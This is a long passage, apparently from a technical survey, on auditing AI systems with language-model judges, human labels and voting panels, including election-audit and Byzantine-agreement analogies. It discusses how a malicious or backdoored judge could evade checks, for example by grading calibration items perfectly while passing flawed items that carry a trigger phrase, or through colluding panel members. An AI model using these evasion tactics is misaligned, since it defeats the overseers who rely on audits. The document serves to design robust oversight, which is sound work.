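The next step translates the limit into the judge's terms. If exactly 10% of outputs were flawed, the judge would fail 0.10 × 0.7 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 16% of everything. Certifying any system below 16% would be too lenient, because a borderline system would get through by luck about half the time. The threshold therefore has to drop by a safety margin, which covers the uncertainty in the large dataset and in both of the judge's error rates:

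threshold = 0.16 − 1.645 × √(0.16 × 0.84/10,000 + 0.10² × 0.7 × 0.3/10 + 0.90² × 0.1 × 0.9/190) = 0.119.

The organiser certifies the system if the judge marks fewer than 11.9% of the 10,000 outputs as failures. Nearly all of the margin comes from the 200 human labels, because the term for the 10,000 judged outputs contributes only about 2% of the variance.

This reduces statistical power, the probability of certifying a system that deserves it. Suppose the true failure rate is only 5%. The judge then fails 13% of the system's outputs on average, which is above the threshold, so this safe system usually isn't certified. The alternative is to ignore the judge and certify the system if people find at most 12 flaws in the 200 outputs they check.

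| Evidence | Chance of certifying a system that fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 80% |
| The same labels and a judge that catches 70% of flaws and wrongly fails 10% of sound outputs | 33% |
| The same labels and a judge that catches 95% of flaws and wrongly fails 2% of sound outputs | 99% |

So a mediocre judge makes the test much worse, and a very good one makes it much better. Feng and colleagues derive a general condition for when the judge helps. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, their test was more powerful than using human labels alone when the judge was reliable. Prediction-powered methods were usually even more powerful. They accept the lower power because their test shows the organiser what kind of errors the judge makes.

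They describe the 5% limit as "strictly controlled", which is stronger than what they prove. The theorem limits the chance of false certification to 5% plus an extra term that shrinks as the samples grow, and it gives no figure for that term. With only 10 flawed outputs in the calibration set, the extra term could matter. (For very small calibration sets or rare failures, Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial limits as future work.)

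The 5% also has to be an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, although the theorem states it for a given set. When the judged dataset is huge, the 200 human labels practically settle the verdict on a borderline system, so an organiser with an unlucky calibration set will certify that system almost every time. Feng and colleagues also warn against using the same labels to choose the judge and to calibrate it, since the judge that scores best on those labels will do so partly by luck.

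### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

Small calibration sets can give absurd estimates of a judge's error rates. In April 2026, several of the same researchers proposed a remedy called constrained maximum likelihood, which rules out implausible values from the start (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*).

Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the failure rate, specificity and false fail rate that together make the observed counts most probable. The constrained version limits the judge's specificity and false fail rate to one interval each. Shen and colleagues build these intervals from the human-labelled data. They start by assuming that every value is equally plausible, update on the labels, and keep the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. If the judge caught 7 of 10 flawed outputs, for example, the estimate of its specificity is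 restricted to between about 0.51 and 0.82. The interval narrows with more labels.

On real datasets this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that don't split the data into groups. Splitting the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. These gains are useful but modest. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, they are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more labels.

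The method reduces variance but introduces some bias. Shen and colleagues show that if an organiser fixes the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, the bias remains however much data there is. When 5% of outputs are flawed, a mistake in the assumed false fail rate has 19 times the effect of an equal mistake in the assumed specificity, because there are 19 times as many sound outputs as flawed ones. Intervals built from the data reduce this problem, but a 75% interval will still miss the true value about a quarter of the time. Their theory covers only fixed values, not the intervals they use.

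More importantly for an audit, constrained maximum likelihood estimates a failure rate but doesn't limit the chance of certifying an unsafe system. It seems better suited to tracking that rate from week to week than to deciding whether a system passes.

### Letting the judge abstain

All these methods use the judge's verdict on every item, even when the judge is close to guessing. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets the judge abstain. Its judges compare pairs of answers, and the verdicts they do give are meant to agree with the human majority at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%.

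The method needs a confidence score for each item. Language models' stated confidence was far too high, so Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times, each time with examples of a different human annotator's choices, and average the results. Confidence is low if these simulated annotators disagree.

A calibration set then determines how much confidence is enough. The organiser starts with a very strict threshold, counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the items above it, and computes an exact upper limit on the true disagreement rate. If the limit is acceptable, the organiser relaxes the threshold and repeats the test until one fails, then keeps the last threshold that passed. Suppose 200 calibration items clear a threshold and the target is at most 10% disagreement. With 12 disagreements, the 90% upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. With 16, the limit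 is about 11% and the search ends, even though the raw rate is 8%.

When a cheap judge isn't confident, the item goes to a stronger, more expensive one, and if the strongest isn't confident either, the item is left unjudged. Jung and colleagues used 500 calibration items and required the target to hold in at least 90% of repeated trials. On a set of summaries with a 90% target, the system judged 55.7% of the items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits. Trusting GPT-4-turbo whenever it was at least 90% confident met the target in only 42% of splits. The guarantee also held when the answers in the calibration and test sets came from different models.

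The organisers of an audit would naturally hand the remaining 44% of items to people. Jung and colleagues didn't test this, and people might find these items hard to judge. On chatbot answers, annotators agreed with the majority 90% of the time on items the system judged, but 82% of the time on items it declined to judge. Dorner and colleagues warn that dropping these items instead may bias the audit, since the audited system's pass rate can be much higher on easy items than on hard ones.

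An average agreement rate is also a weak guarantee when flaws are rare, because a judge that passes everything would still agree with people most of the time. This is less of a problem when the judge compares two answers, but an auditor using the method to pass or fail items would need a separate guarantee for flawed ones.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind can at most halve the number of human labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Two hundred labels plus unlimited grades from such a judge are worth no more than 400 labels.

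The harder part of the proof shows that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. The other part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half, which takes only a few lines to prove for a judge that is more likely to fail flawed items than sound ones.

Let f be the share of the model's outputs that are flawed, g the share the judge fails, and c the share that are flawed and that the judge also fails. The judge's mistakes are the flaws it misses, f − c, and its false alarms, g − c. If it errs at least as often as the model does, these add up to at least f, which means that g is at least 2c. In other words, at most half of its alarms are real. The squared correlation is

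ρ² = (c − fg)² / [f(1 − f) × g(1 − g)].

Since c is at most f, c − fg is at most f(1 − g). Since c is also at most g/2, c − fg is at most g(1 − f)/2. The product of these two bounds is half the denominator of ρ², so ρ² is at most one half.

The judge in the running example falls short of the limit. On a batch that is half sound, ρ² is 0.375, so the judge can make 200 labels worth at most 320. That maximum drops to about 264 when 90% of the batch is sound.

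Dorner and colleagues checked this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot tasks. With pass-or-fail grades, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B. The models are old now, but the limit still holds for better judges if the models they evaluate improve just as fast.

The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, so it doesn't apply where checking is much easier. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises from 2 to 20. The theorem also covers only unbiased methods, so constrained maximum likelihood could in principle exceed the ceiling by accepting some bias.

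### Checking after the verdicts are final

All the calibrated methods assume that a judge behaves on new items as it did on the calibration set. A malicious judge could grade every calibration item perfectly and later pass any flawed item that contains a particular phrase. The correction formula would then use a sensitivity and specificity of 1 and would not correct for the false passes.

Drawing the sample after the verdicts are final solves most of this problem. The judge first grades everything. The organiser then locks the verdicts, perhaps by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, as TRUST does with votes, and only afterwards draws a random sample of the approvals for people to re-check.

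Suppose people re-check 300 approvals and find no errors. If 1% of all the approvals were false, the probability of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049, and it would be lower for any higher share. The organiser can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the approvals are false. The limit would be about 1.6% with one error in the sample and about 2.1% with two.

The bound is the same whether the judge is biased, shares its blind spots with other models, or takes orders from the developer, because the only randomness is in the organiser's draw. The number of approvals also matters little, whether it is 10,000 or 10 million. Prediction-powered inference can combine the sample with the judge's other grades. If people label a random sample of the whole batch after the verdicts are final, the resulting estimate is unbiased even when the judge is malicious, though such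 a judge may not reduce the number of labels needed.

The bound depends on the sample's timing and randomness, so both need protecting. If the judge could predict the draw, it would be honest on just those 300 items. If an organiser who found an error could discard the sample and draw another, a batch with 1% false approvals would have about a 40% chance of producing a clean sample within ten attempts. The sample contains only approvals, so it gives no information about false fails, which need a sample of their own.

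The bound limits the share of false approvals, which is not always what matters. If 1% of 100,000 approvals are false, 1,000 flawed items still pass. An attacker who needs one dangerous item to pass has a 99.7% chance of avoiding a random sample of 300. To catch that item with 95% probability, people would have to re-check 95% of the approvals. Random re-checking therefore protects well against a judge that is often wrong, but very poorly against one that deliberately approves a single dangerous item.

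### How election audits use the same idea

Some election officials already use this logic to check vote-counting machines. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes a procedure that assumes nothing about the machines' accuracy and treats people's reading of the paper ballots as correct. Officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that this process leaves a wrong result uncorrected, whatever the cause, including deliberate fraud.

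In the simplest version, a *ballot-polling audit*, officials need to know only who reportedly won and with what share of the votes. If the reported share is 60%, Lindeman and Stark subtract an allowance of one percentage point, which leaves 59%. The officials start with a score of 1. For each ballot drawn, they multiply the score by 2 × 0.59 = 1.18 if the ballot is for the reported winner and by 2 × 0.41 = 0.82 if it is for somebody else. They stop and confirm the result if the score passes 9.9, and they order a full hand count if it falls below 0.011.

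If the first 14 ballots are all for the winner, the score is 1.18¹⁴ = 10.15 and the audit is over. More typically, the winner has 60 of the first 100 ballots, for a score of 7.3, and 72 of the first 120, for a score of 10.9.

The risk limit follows from how the score behaves in a tie, when each ballot is equally likely to multiply it by 1.18 or 0.82. These average to 1, so the score is like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who can't go into debt has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten. If the reported winner actually lost, the odds are against the gambler and the chance is smaller. *RAIRE* (2019), a paper on auditing ranked-choice elections, gives the general threshold as 1 divided by the risk limit. The figure of 9.9 is slightly below 10 because the audit can also end with a full hand count.

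This solves the problem of the organiser who keeps drawing new samples, because officials can look at the score after every ballot without weakening the guarantee. The same rule works for a judge's approvals. To rule out with 95% confidence that at least 1% are false, an organiser could multiply the score by 0.998/0.99 for each sound approval and by 0.2 for each false one, stopping when it reaches 20. That takes 373 checks if all the approvals are sound, and each false one adds about 200.

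A close result takes far more ballots to confirm than a clear one. Lindeman and Stark expect to need 120 ballots if the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%, almost regardless of how many people voted. About 97 ballots would have been enough to confirm Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where 13.7 million people voted. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) applies an older method to the 2016 presidential election and calculates a first sample of 181 ballots for Alabama and 96,608 for Florida, where the margin was 1.2 points. The paper's own method roughly halves both samples.

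Comparing a machine's and a person's readings of the same ballot can save far more work. Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark (2023) estimates that this method would have needed about 1,300. This is encouraging for audits of AI systems because an automated judge gives a separate verdict on every item, so each verdict can always be compared with a person's.

The analogy with elections is weaker in two ways. Election officials can fall back on a full hand count, but people often can't re-check every item an automated judge has graded. Officials also only need to establish who won, so a few thousand misread ballots may be harmless in a landslide. A few thousand false approvals by an automated judge may still do harm.

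### If the human labels are wrong

Each of these guarantees depends on the accuracy of the human labels behind it, and even honest labelling mistakes can undermine it. If people mislabel a random 10% of a calibration set that is half sound and half flawed, the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 will appear to have a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.64. When it grades a batch that is 90% sound, it passes 84%, and correcting that score with the mistaken estimates gives 100%. The corrected rate implies that the batch has no flaws, and it is further from the true 90% than the raw score.

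A corrupt labeller can choose where to make these errors. If the labeller marks flawed outputs as sound when the judge rightly failed them, the judge looks oversensitive, and the test by Feng and colleagues discounts the flaws it correctly catches. Suppose there are 400 human labels and the judge catches 95% of flaws and wrongly fails 2% of sound outputs. Changing ten labels this way raises the failure rate that counts as borderline from 10% to about 12%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate. Constrained maximum likelihood is no safer, because it uses the same labels both to estimate the judge's error rates and to set the limits on them.

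The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* still holds if people make mistakes, but it only covers agreement with them. If people are right on 90% of the judged items and the judge agrees with them on 90%, the judge could be right on as few as 80%. Dorner and colleagues point out that the label-saving theorem applies to any imperfect evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. Workers who are less accurate than the model they evaluate are in the same position as the weak judge, so somebody more reliable has to check them.

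Election audits treat paper ballots as the trusted record. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. An AI audit has a similar weakness if the people re-checking an approval see only the judge's summary of the item.

Random re-checking degrades more gradually when people are careless. If they miss 30% of false approvals but raise no false alarms, a clean sample of 300 bounds the share of false approvals at 1.4% instead of 1%. TRUST assumes that people are wrong 30% of the time in both directions. That would be a bigger problem, because 300 sound approvals would then produce about 90 false alarms and a clean sample would almost never occur.

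When one re-checker is corrupt, the limit that a clean result sets on the share of false approvals depends on how many people divide the work. If the corrupt person re-checks all 300 approvals alone, a clean result sets no limit. If the organiser divides the sample at random among three people and only one is corrupt, the other two honestly check 200 approvals, and a clean result limits the false share to about 1.5%.

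## The view that any evaluator may be corrupted

Calibration relies on the people who supply the labels, and TRUST relies on the operators of its language models. An attacker who knows which seats the organiser trusts will target them. Worst-case analysts therefore assume only that at most f of the k seats are corrupt. They want a bound that holds whichever seats those are, whether people or models fill them, and however they coordinate.

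The best argument for this position is that an organiser rarely knows why a vote is wrong. A bribed physician, a model with a hidden trigger, a stolen password and a software bug can all produce the same false "pass". Counting bad seats covers all these cases without a theory of anybody's motives. It also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they reach no more than f seats, but the organiser has to justify the value of f.

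### Drawing a committee from a partly corrupt pool

Suppose 30% of a large pool of evaluators are malicious. The organiser draws five at random, and a verdict in either direction needs four agreeing votes. Honest evaluators are always right in this example. Two malicious members can block the true verdict, because only three honest votes remain, and four can force a false one. The probabilities are

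at least two malicious: 1 − 0.7⁵ − 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.47

at least four malicious: 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.031.

Lowering the quorum to three votes prevents two malicious members from blocking a true verdict, but it allows three to force a false one, with probability 0.163.

If the organiser responds to blocking by drawing new committees until one reaches a quorum, the chance that the final verdict is false rises from 3.1% to 0.031/(0.031 + 0.528), or 5.5%.

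These figures apply when the attacker chooses the malicious evaluators before the draw. If the attacker can wait until after the draw, they can always block a verdict or force a false one. Keeping the membership secret until everyone has voted helps, though members can still reveal themselves to someone offering bribes.

### Where the one-third limit comes from

If nobody trustworthy counts the votes, a dishonest evaluator can report one vote to some colleagues and a different vote to others. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates this difficulty with a commander who sends several lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

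If one of three generals is a traitor, they can't guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 claims to have heard "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. The commander may be loyal, so Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who really heard "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do different things.

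Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander said and then follows the majority of the three reports. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

The result extends to larger armies. If 3m generals could cope with m traitors, three generals could each play the parts of m generals and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Coping with m traitors therefore takes at least 3m + 1 generals, and Lamport and colleagues give a method that works with that number.

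The limit depends on how the generals communicate. If they can sign messages and nobody can forge a signature, a commander who sends two different orders leaves proof, and the loyal lieutenants can agree however many traitors there are. But this method assumes everyone notices when a message is missing. An organiser with a deadline often can't tell a slow honest evaluator from a silent malicious one. If f of the k evaluators may never answer, the organiser can wait for only k − f votes, and f of those may be malicious. Honest votes are certain to outnumber malicious ones only if k − 2f is greater than f, so f must again be less than one-third of k.

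An organiser who receives every vote can tolerate almost half the seats being malicious. When the committee is a random sample, the number of seats needed depends heavily on whether the limit is a half or a third. If 30% of the pool is malicious, a committee of 31 has less than a 1% chance of a malicious majority, but keeping the malicious share below one-third with the same confidence takes roughly 1,000 seats. If 20% of the pool is malicious, roughly 60 seats are enough to keep the share below one-third.

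### Agreement on a false verdict

Evaluators can agree on a false verdict. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty sensor may supply a meaningless reading, and their method then only ensures that every computer uses the same one. They worry little about traitors swinging a majority vote, because a few traitors can do so only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That may be true of battle plans, but if eight honest evaluators split five to three over whether a calculation is correct, one of the two verdicts is false.

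*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reports a case like this from a test of its own protocol. Ten language-model agents judged whether some evidence supported a claim about the climate. The benchmark's answer was "insufficient". Five of the eight honest agents gave that answer, and the other three voted "support". Two malicious agents also voted "support", which tied the vote at five to five. The protocol's published tie-break favours "support", so it certified that verdict with five valid signatures, two of them from the malicious agents.

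The two attackers needed a copy of the rules but didn't have to forge any signatures. Xu and colleagues conclude that agreement on the record, a valid certificate and similar supporting arguments don't together imply a correct verdict. They prove that, with f malicious agents, a verdict that leads by more than f votes is the honest agents' favourite, because it would still lead if the f malicious votes were removed. With two malicious agents, this guarantee requires a lead of at least three votes.

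Their repaired protocol requires a lead of only one vote. This removed the error in their 50-claim test and reduced the share of claims that got a verdict by at most two percentage points. But malicious agents can still change the result. If the honest agents split four, three and one among three possible verdicts, two malicious votes can put the runner-up ahead by five to four. A lead of more than f identifies the most common verdict among the honest agents, but how often that verdict is right still depends on their error rate.

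### Why a median survives bad scores

Some audits collect scores instead of votes, which lets a corrupted evaluator distort the result more. The standard description of such data is the *contamination model*, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. In this model, each score comes from a reliable source with probability 1 − α and from an arbitrary source with probability α.

Suppose five evaluators score an answer out of 10. The *trimmed mean* in the table drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the other three.

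| What happens | Scores | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7 |
| One evaluator gives 0 | 0, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 7 |
| Two evaluators give 0 | 0, 0, 6, 7, 7 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6 |
| Three evaluators give 0 | 0, 0, 0, 6, 7 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A software error records one 8 as 100 | 6, 7, 7, 8, 100 | 25.6 | 7.3 | 7 |

With a pass mark of 5, two corrupt evaluators can fail this answer under the mean or the trimmed mean but not under the median. As long as bad scores are in the minority, the median stays within the range of the honest scores. The trimmed mean is guaranteed to stay within that range only if there are no more bad scores than scores trimmed from each end.

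For yes-or-no votes, the median is just the majority verdict, so a panel that votes already has this protection.

Taking the median of a panel's scores limits the harm corrupt evaluators can do but doesn't remove it, however large the panel. If honest scores follow a bell curve and corrupt evaluators all give top marks, the median of a very large panel is 0.14 standard deviations too high when 10% of evaluators are corrupt and 0.57 too high when 30% are.

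### RoPoLL's theorem for panels of language models

*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, June 2026) applies the contamination model to panels of language models acting as judges. Each judge gives an answer several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for correctness. With some probability a judge's scores are arbitrary, and otherwise they scatter around the true ones. Panels usually average the judges' scores, but RoPoLL uses the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' sets of scores.

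For a single score, this is the ordinary median. With several scores, it also gives less weight to unusual combinations. If the true scores are (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5, a corrupt judge could submit (0, 5). Both numbers are permissible, but the pair is far from the other judges' pairs.

Acharya and colleagues prove that corruption can bias the average score without limit, regardless of the number of judges. This is true only if a corrupt judge can submit scores outside the scale. On a 0–4 scale, 10% corruption can bias the average by at most 0.4.

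The main theorem concerns N judges with an average corruption rate α below one half. The analyst chooses a safety margin β between 0 and ½ − α. With probability at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), the geometric median is then within

ρ × (1 − α − β)/√(1 − 2α − 2β)

of the true scores. The radius ρ depends on how widely honest judges scatter and on how many scores each gives.

The proof first uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that, with the stated probability, at least a share 1 − α − β of the judges are within ρ of the truth. It then uses a geometric argument to show that the other judges can't move the median far from the truth. If they did, the judges near the truth would all lie in nearly the same direction from the median, and moving it towards them would shorten its total distance to all the judges.

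For the three-judge panels that Acharya and colleagues recommend, the theorem guarantees very little. Since β must be below one half, the guaranteed probability can't exceed 1 − exp(−0.375), or 31%, even with no corruption. With 10% corruption and β = 0.3, a 95% guarantee requires 67 judges. This weakness comes more from the proof than from the panel. If each judge independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at most one of the three is corrupt is 97%.

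### What RoPoLL's experiments tested

Acharya and colleagues ran 13 open-weight models, from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three collections of chatbot answers with reference scores. They then formed four panels of three judges.

Some judges failed without any attacker. When a model's output doesn't follow the required format, the software that reads it records zeros. This happened 0.6% of the time on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest model failed on 33% of the items. These failures are easy to detect, so an organiser could treat them as missing votes. The experiments didn't measure how well RoPoLL handles natural failures, because Acharya and colleagues dropped them from the uncorrupted runs and substituted artificial corruption in the others. They name a large test on natural failures as the most important next step.

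The table compares the average with RoPoLL by root mean square error, a measure of the typical distance from the reference scores.

| Artificial corruption | Average | RoPoLL |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros, or the mirror image of the reference scores | At most about 0.3 from RoPoLL | At most about 0.3 from the average |
| Each score set at random to the minimum or maximum, 30% of the time | 1.45 | 1.18 |
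| Wild values far outside the scale, 40% of the time | 4,951 | 9.2 |

RoPoLL's typical error of 9.2 in the last row is worse than the largest error a random guess on the scale could make, even though the row appears to strongly favour RoPoLL. The dataset has five scores, each between 0 and 4, so two sets of permissible scores can differ by at most 8.9. With 40% corruption, two or more of the three judges are corrupt on 35% of the items, and no median is robust to that. Rejecting scores outside the scale would stop this attack under either method.

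The 19% improvement in the middle row is more convincing. RoPoLL also loses little accuracy on uncorrupted panels, where its error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's. The paper's headline comparison is less fair. A panel with 38 billion parameters in total beat a single model with 675 billion, by 1.18 to 1.55, but the researchers also corrupted 30% of the large model's scores, and there were no other models' scores to offset the corrupted ones.

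The experiments only corrupted judges independently of one another, so they don't cover coordinated attacks. Acharya and colleagues extend the theorem to judges whose failures are correlated. The guarantee then holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(β²N_eff), where N_eff is the effective number of votes. Because β is below one half, this bound is positive only if N_eff exceeds 4. They measured correlations of about 0.5, which keep N_eff near 2 however many judges the organiser adds, so the extended theorem guarantees nothing for panels of these models. They concede that it fails for three judges and give an example of a larger panel for which it should work, with N_eff up to 7 and β = 0.2. But those values also give a negative probability.

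### The Proof of Quality experiments

Proof of Quality is a scheme for paying strangers to run language models. Small evaluator models score each answer, and the combined score determines the payment. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, January 2026) simulates attacks on a pool of five evaluators, from which the scheme draws three for each answer. It compares four ways to combine the scores: the mean, the median, a trimmed mean and an adaptive mean, which gives more weight to evaluators that have stayed close to the consensus.

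The table gives the change in the average payment when 80% of the evaluators are malicious.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Adaptive mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Make large changes now and then, in either direction | −2.2% | −0.8% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lower every score | −52.1% | −57.2% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raise every score | +39.3% | +44.9% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

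The median and the trimmed mean give identical results because dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves only the middle one. Both do worse than the mean when attackers all push in the same direction. This is expected, because when four of the five evaluators are malicious, any three drawn include at least two of them, and the median is always a malicious evaluator's score. The first two attacks push scores up as often as down, so average payments barely change even if individual payments are badly wrong.

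Because the scheme samples three evaluators from a pool of five, malicious evaluators can hold a majority of the sample even when most of the pool is honest. One malicious evaluator can never form a majority of the three sampled. Two do so 30% of the time, although 60% of the pool is honest, and three do so 70% of the time.

In a test without any attack, Tian and colleagues found that one honest evaluator tended to give higher scores to worse answers. They measured quality by the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. This evaluator's scores had a correlation of −0.487 with quality, and −0.635 on question answering, but on summaries the correlation was close to zero, at 0.071. The mean of all five evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.581 with quality and the median 0.748, probably in large part because the median limits this one evaluator's influence.

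The adaptive weights would not have caught this evaluator. They increase whenever an evaluator's score is within five points of the consensus on a ten-point scale, and this one was off by only 2.1 points on average. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that many weights drift up to the maximum, which leaves the adaptive mean almost identical to the ordinary one.

In a March 2026 follow-up, *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, Tian, Ding and colleagues found the same problem in quality signals that sound sensible. The correlation with quality was −0.437 for a measure of how well an answer fits the question and −0.384 for a measure of agreement among evaluators. Both correlations were negative on question answering and weakly positive on summaries. Removing the two measures raised the combined score's correlation with quality from 0.513 to 0.760, although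 the best single evaluator already reached 0.754. Tian and colleagues warn that robust aggregation can't fully repair a signal that measures the wrong thing.

### Telling a mistaken judge from a malicious one

An honest judge who is usually wrong can submit exactly the same votes as a malicious one, so no bound that uses only the votes can distinguish them. A worst-case bound doesn't require the distinction because it counts both as bad judges, but this means that honest judges who are usually wrong reduce the number of malicious judges a panel can tolerate. For example, a median of five scores tolerates two bad judges, so if one is honest but usually wrong, the panel can tolerate only one malicious judge.

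The distinction between honest incompetence and malice affects what the organiser should do next. A small set of trusted labels will expose an honest evaluator whose scores are inverted, and the organiser can then remove it or reverse its scores. The evaluator with a correlation of −0.635 on question answering would, once reversed, be more useful there than another evaluator whose correlation was only 0.422. Good results on a calibration set are decent evidence against honest incompetence but weak evidence against malice, since a malicious evaluator can behave well on that set.

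### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Theorists of *crowdsourcing*, in which many workers label the same items, have asked how much an organiser can learn from the labels alone. Suppose two workers make independent errors at rates ε₁ and ε₂ on yes-or-no questions. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate p₁₂ satisfies

2p₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂).

Three workers give three such equations for three unknown error rates. If the three pairs of workers agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (1 − 2ε₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so the first worker's error rate is 10%. The other two have error rates of 20% and 30%. The calculation requires knowing that the workers are better than chance, but not knowing any of the correct answers.

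Colluding workers break these equations because they agree more often than their accuracy implies. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, prove that an organiser can still recover everyone's error rate if at least n/2 + 2 of the n workers are honest. "Honest" here means that a worker errs at a constant rate below one half, independently of the others. The remaining workers may collude perfectly and choose which items to get wrong. If exactly half the workers are honest, it can be impossible to tell from the agreement rates which half is reliable.

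The extra two workers matter on small panels. Three judges can't meet the condition, and five meet it only if all of them are honest. Seven judges allow one adversary, and thirteen allow four. The guarantee also improves slowly as items are added, because the error in the estimated rates shrinks with the fourth root of the error in the measured agreement rates. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes about 256 times as many items. In Kleindessner and Awasthi's experiments on synthetic and real data, their method beat earlier ones when adversaries were present.

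The products in these equations form a rank-one matrix. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering such a matrix when an adversary has changed an unknown subset of its entries by arbitrary amounts. The paper applies this result to crowdsourced labels.

An organiser who rates a few items personally doesn't need an honest majority, as Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show. Suppose only a fifth of the raters are reliable. They roughly agree on which items are best, so their ratings form a cluster containing at least a fifth of all raters. Attackers can form clusters too, but there is room for at most five of that size. The organiser compares each one with a few personal ratings and keeps the best match. (Two raters seldom see the same items,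 so an algorithm first has to estimate the missing ratings.)

Without the organiser's own ratings, attackers could copy the honest raters' pattern with the items shuffled, and no one could tell from the data which group was honest. The organiser rates items only after everyone else has finished, for the same reason that random re-checking should wait until the verdicts are final.

With 99% probability, the method selects items whose average quality is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible selection. Neither the organiser's work nor each rater's grows with the size of the crowd. For a selection of half the items, a tolerance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a fifth of the raters reliable, the formula requires about 200 ratings from the organiser, before constants and a logarithmic factor, and about 2.5 million from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say the raters' figure is probably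 higher than necessary, but the result clearly applies to large crowds and not to a panel of nine.

### Whether small panels can afford worst-case bounds

Most of these theorems are arguably useless for panels of three to thirteen judges. Three judges are too few for Byzantine agreement with even one traitor, and too few for Kleindessner and Awasthi's result. With three judges, RoPoLL's theorem gives only a 31% guarantee.

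But these theorems aren't needed for a small pass-or-fail panel. If the organiser counts the votes, it is enough to use the earlier calculation for coordinated corruption, in which correct votes from the honest seats must make up a majority of the panel. The table gives the exact probability of a wrong verdict when honest seats err independently 10% of the time.

| Seats | No bad seats | One bad seat | Two bad seats | Four bad seats |
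|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 19% | 100% | – |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.2% | 27% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 41% |
| 13 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 5.3% |

The objection holds for a panel of three. One corrupt member makes the panel wrong 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as a single honest judge. With two corrupt members, a panel of nine is wrong 2.6% of the time and a panel of thirteen 0.3%. At TRUST's prices, the worst-case protection of a thirteen-member panel costs at most $1.30 per item with language models and up to $130 with people.

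Justifying f is harder. Honest judges who share a blind spot count as bad seats on the items it affects, and an attacker who breaks into one company may control every model it runs. If three providers supply a panel of thirteen judges, with five, four and four seats, a break-in at the largest provider leaves eight honest judges, and at least seven of them must be right for a correct majority. With the same 10% error rate per honest judge, the panel is wrong 19% of the time, about as often as a panel of three judges with one bad seat.

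## How human auditors fail, and what payment can do about it

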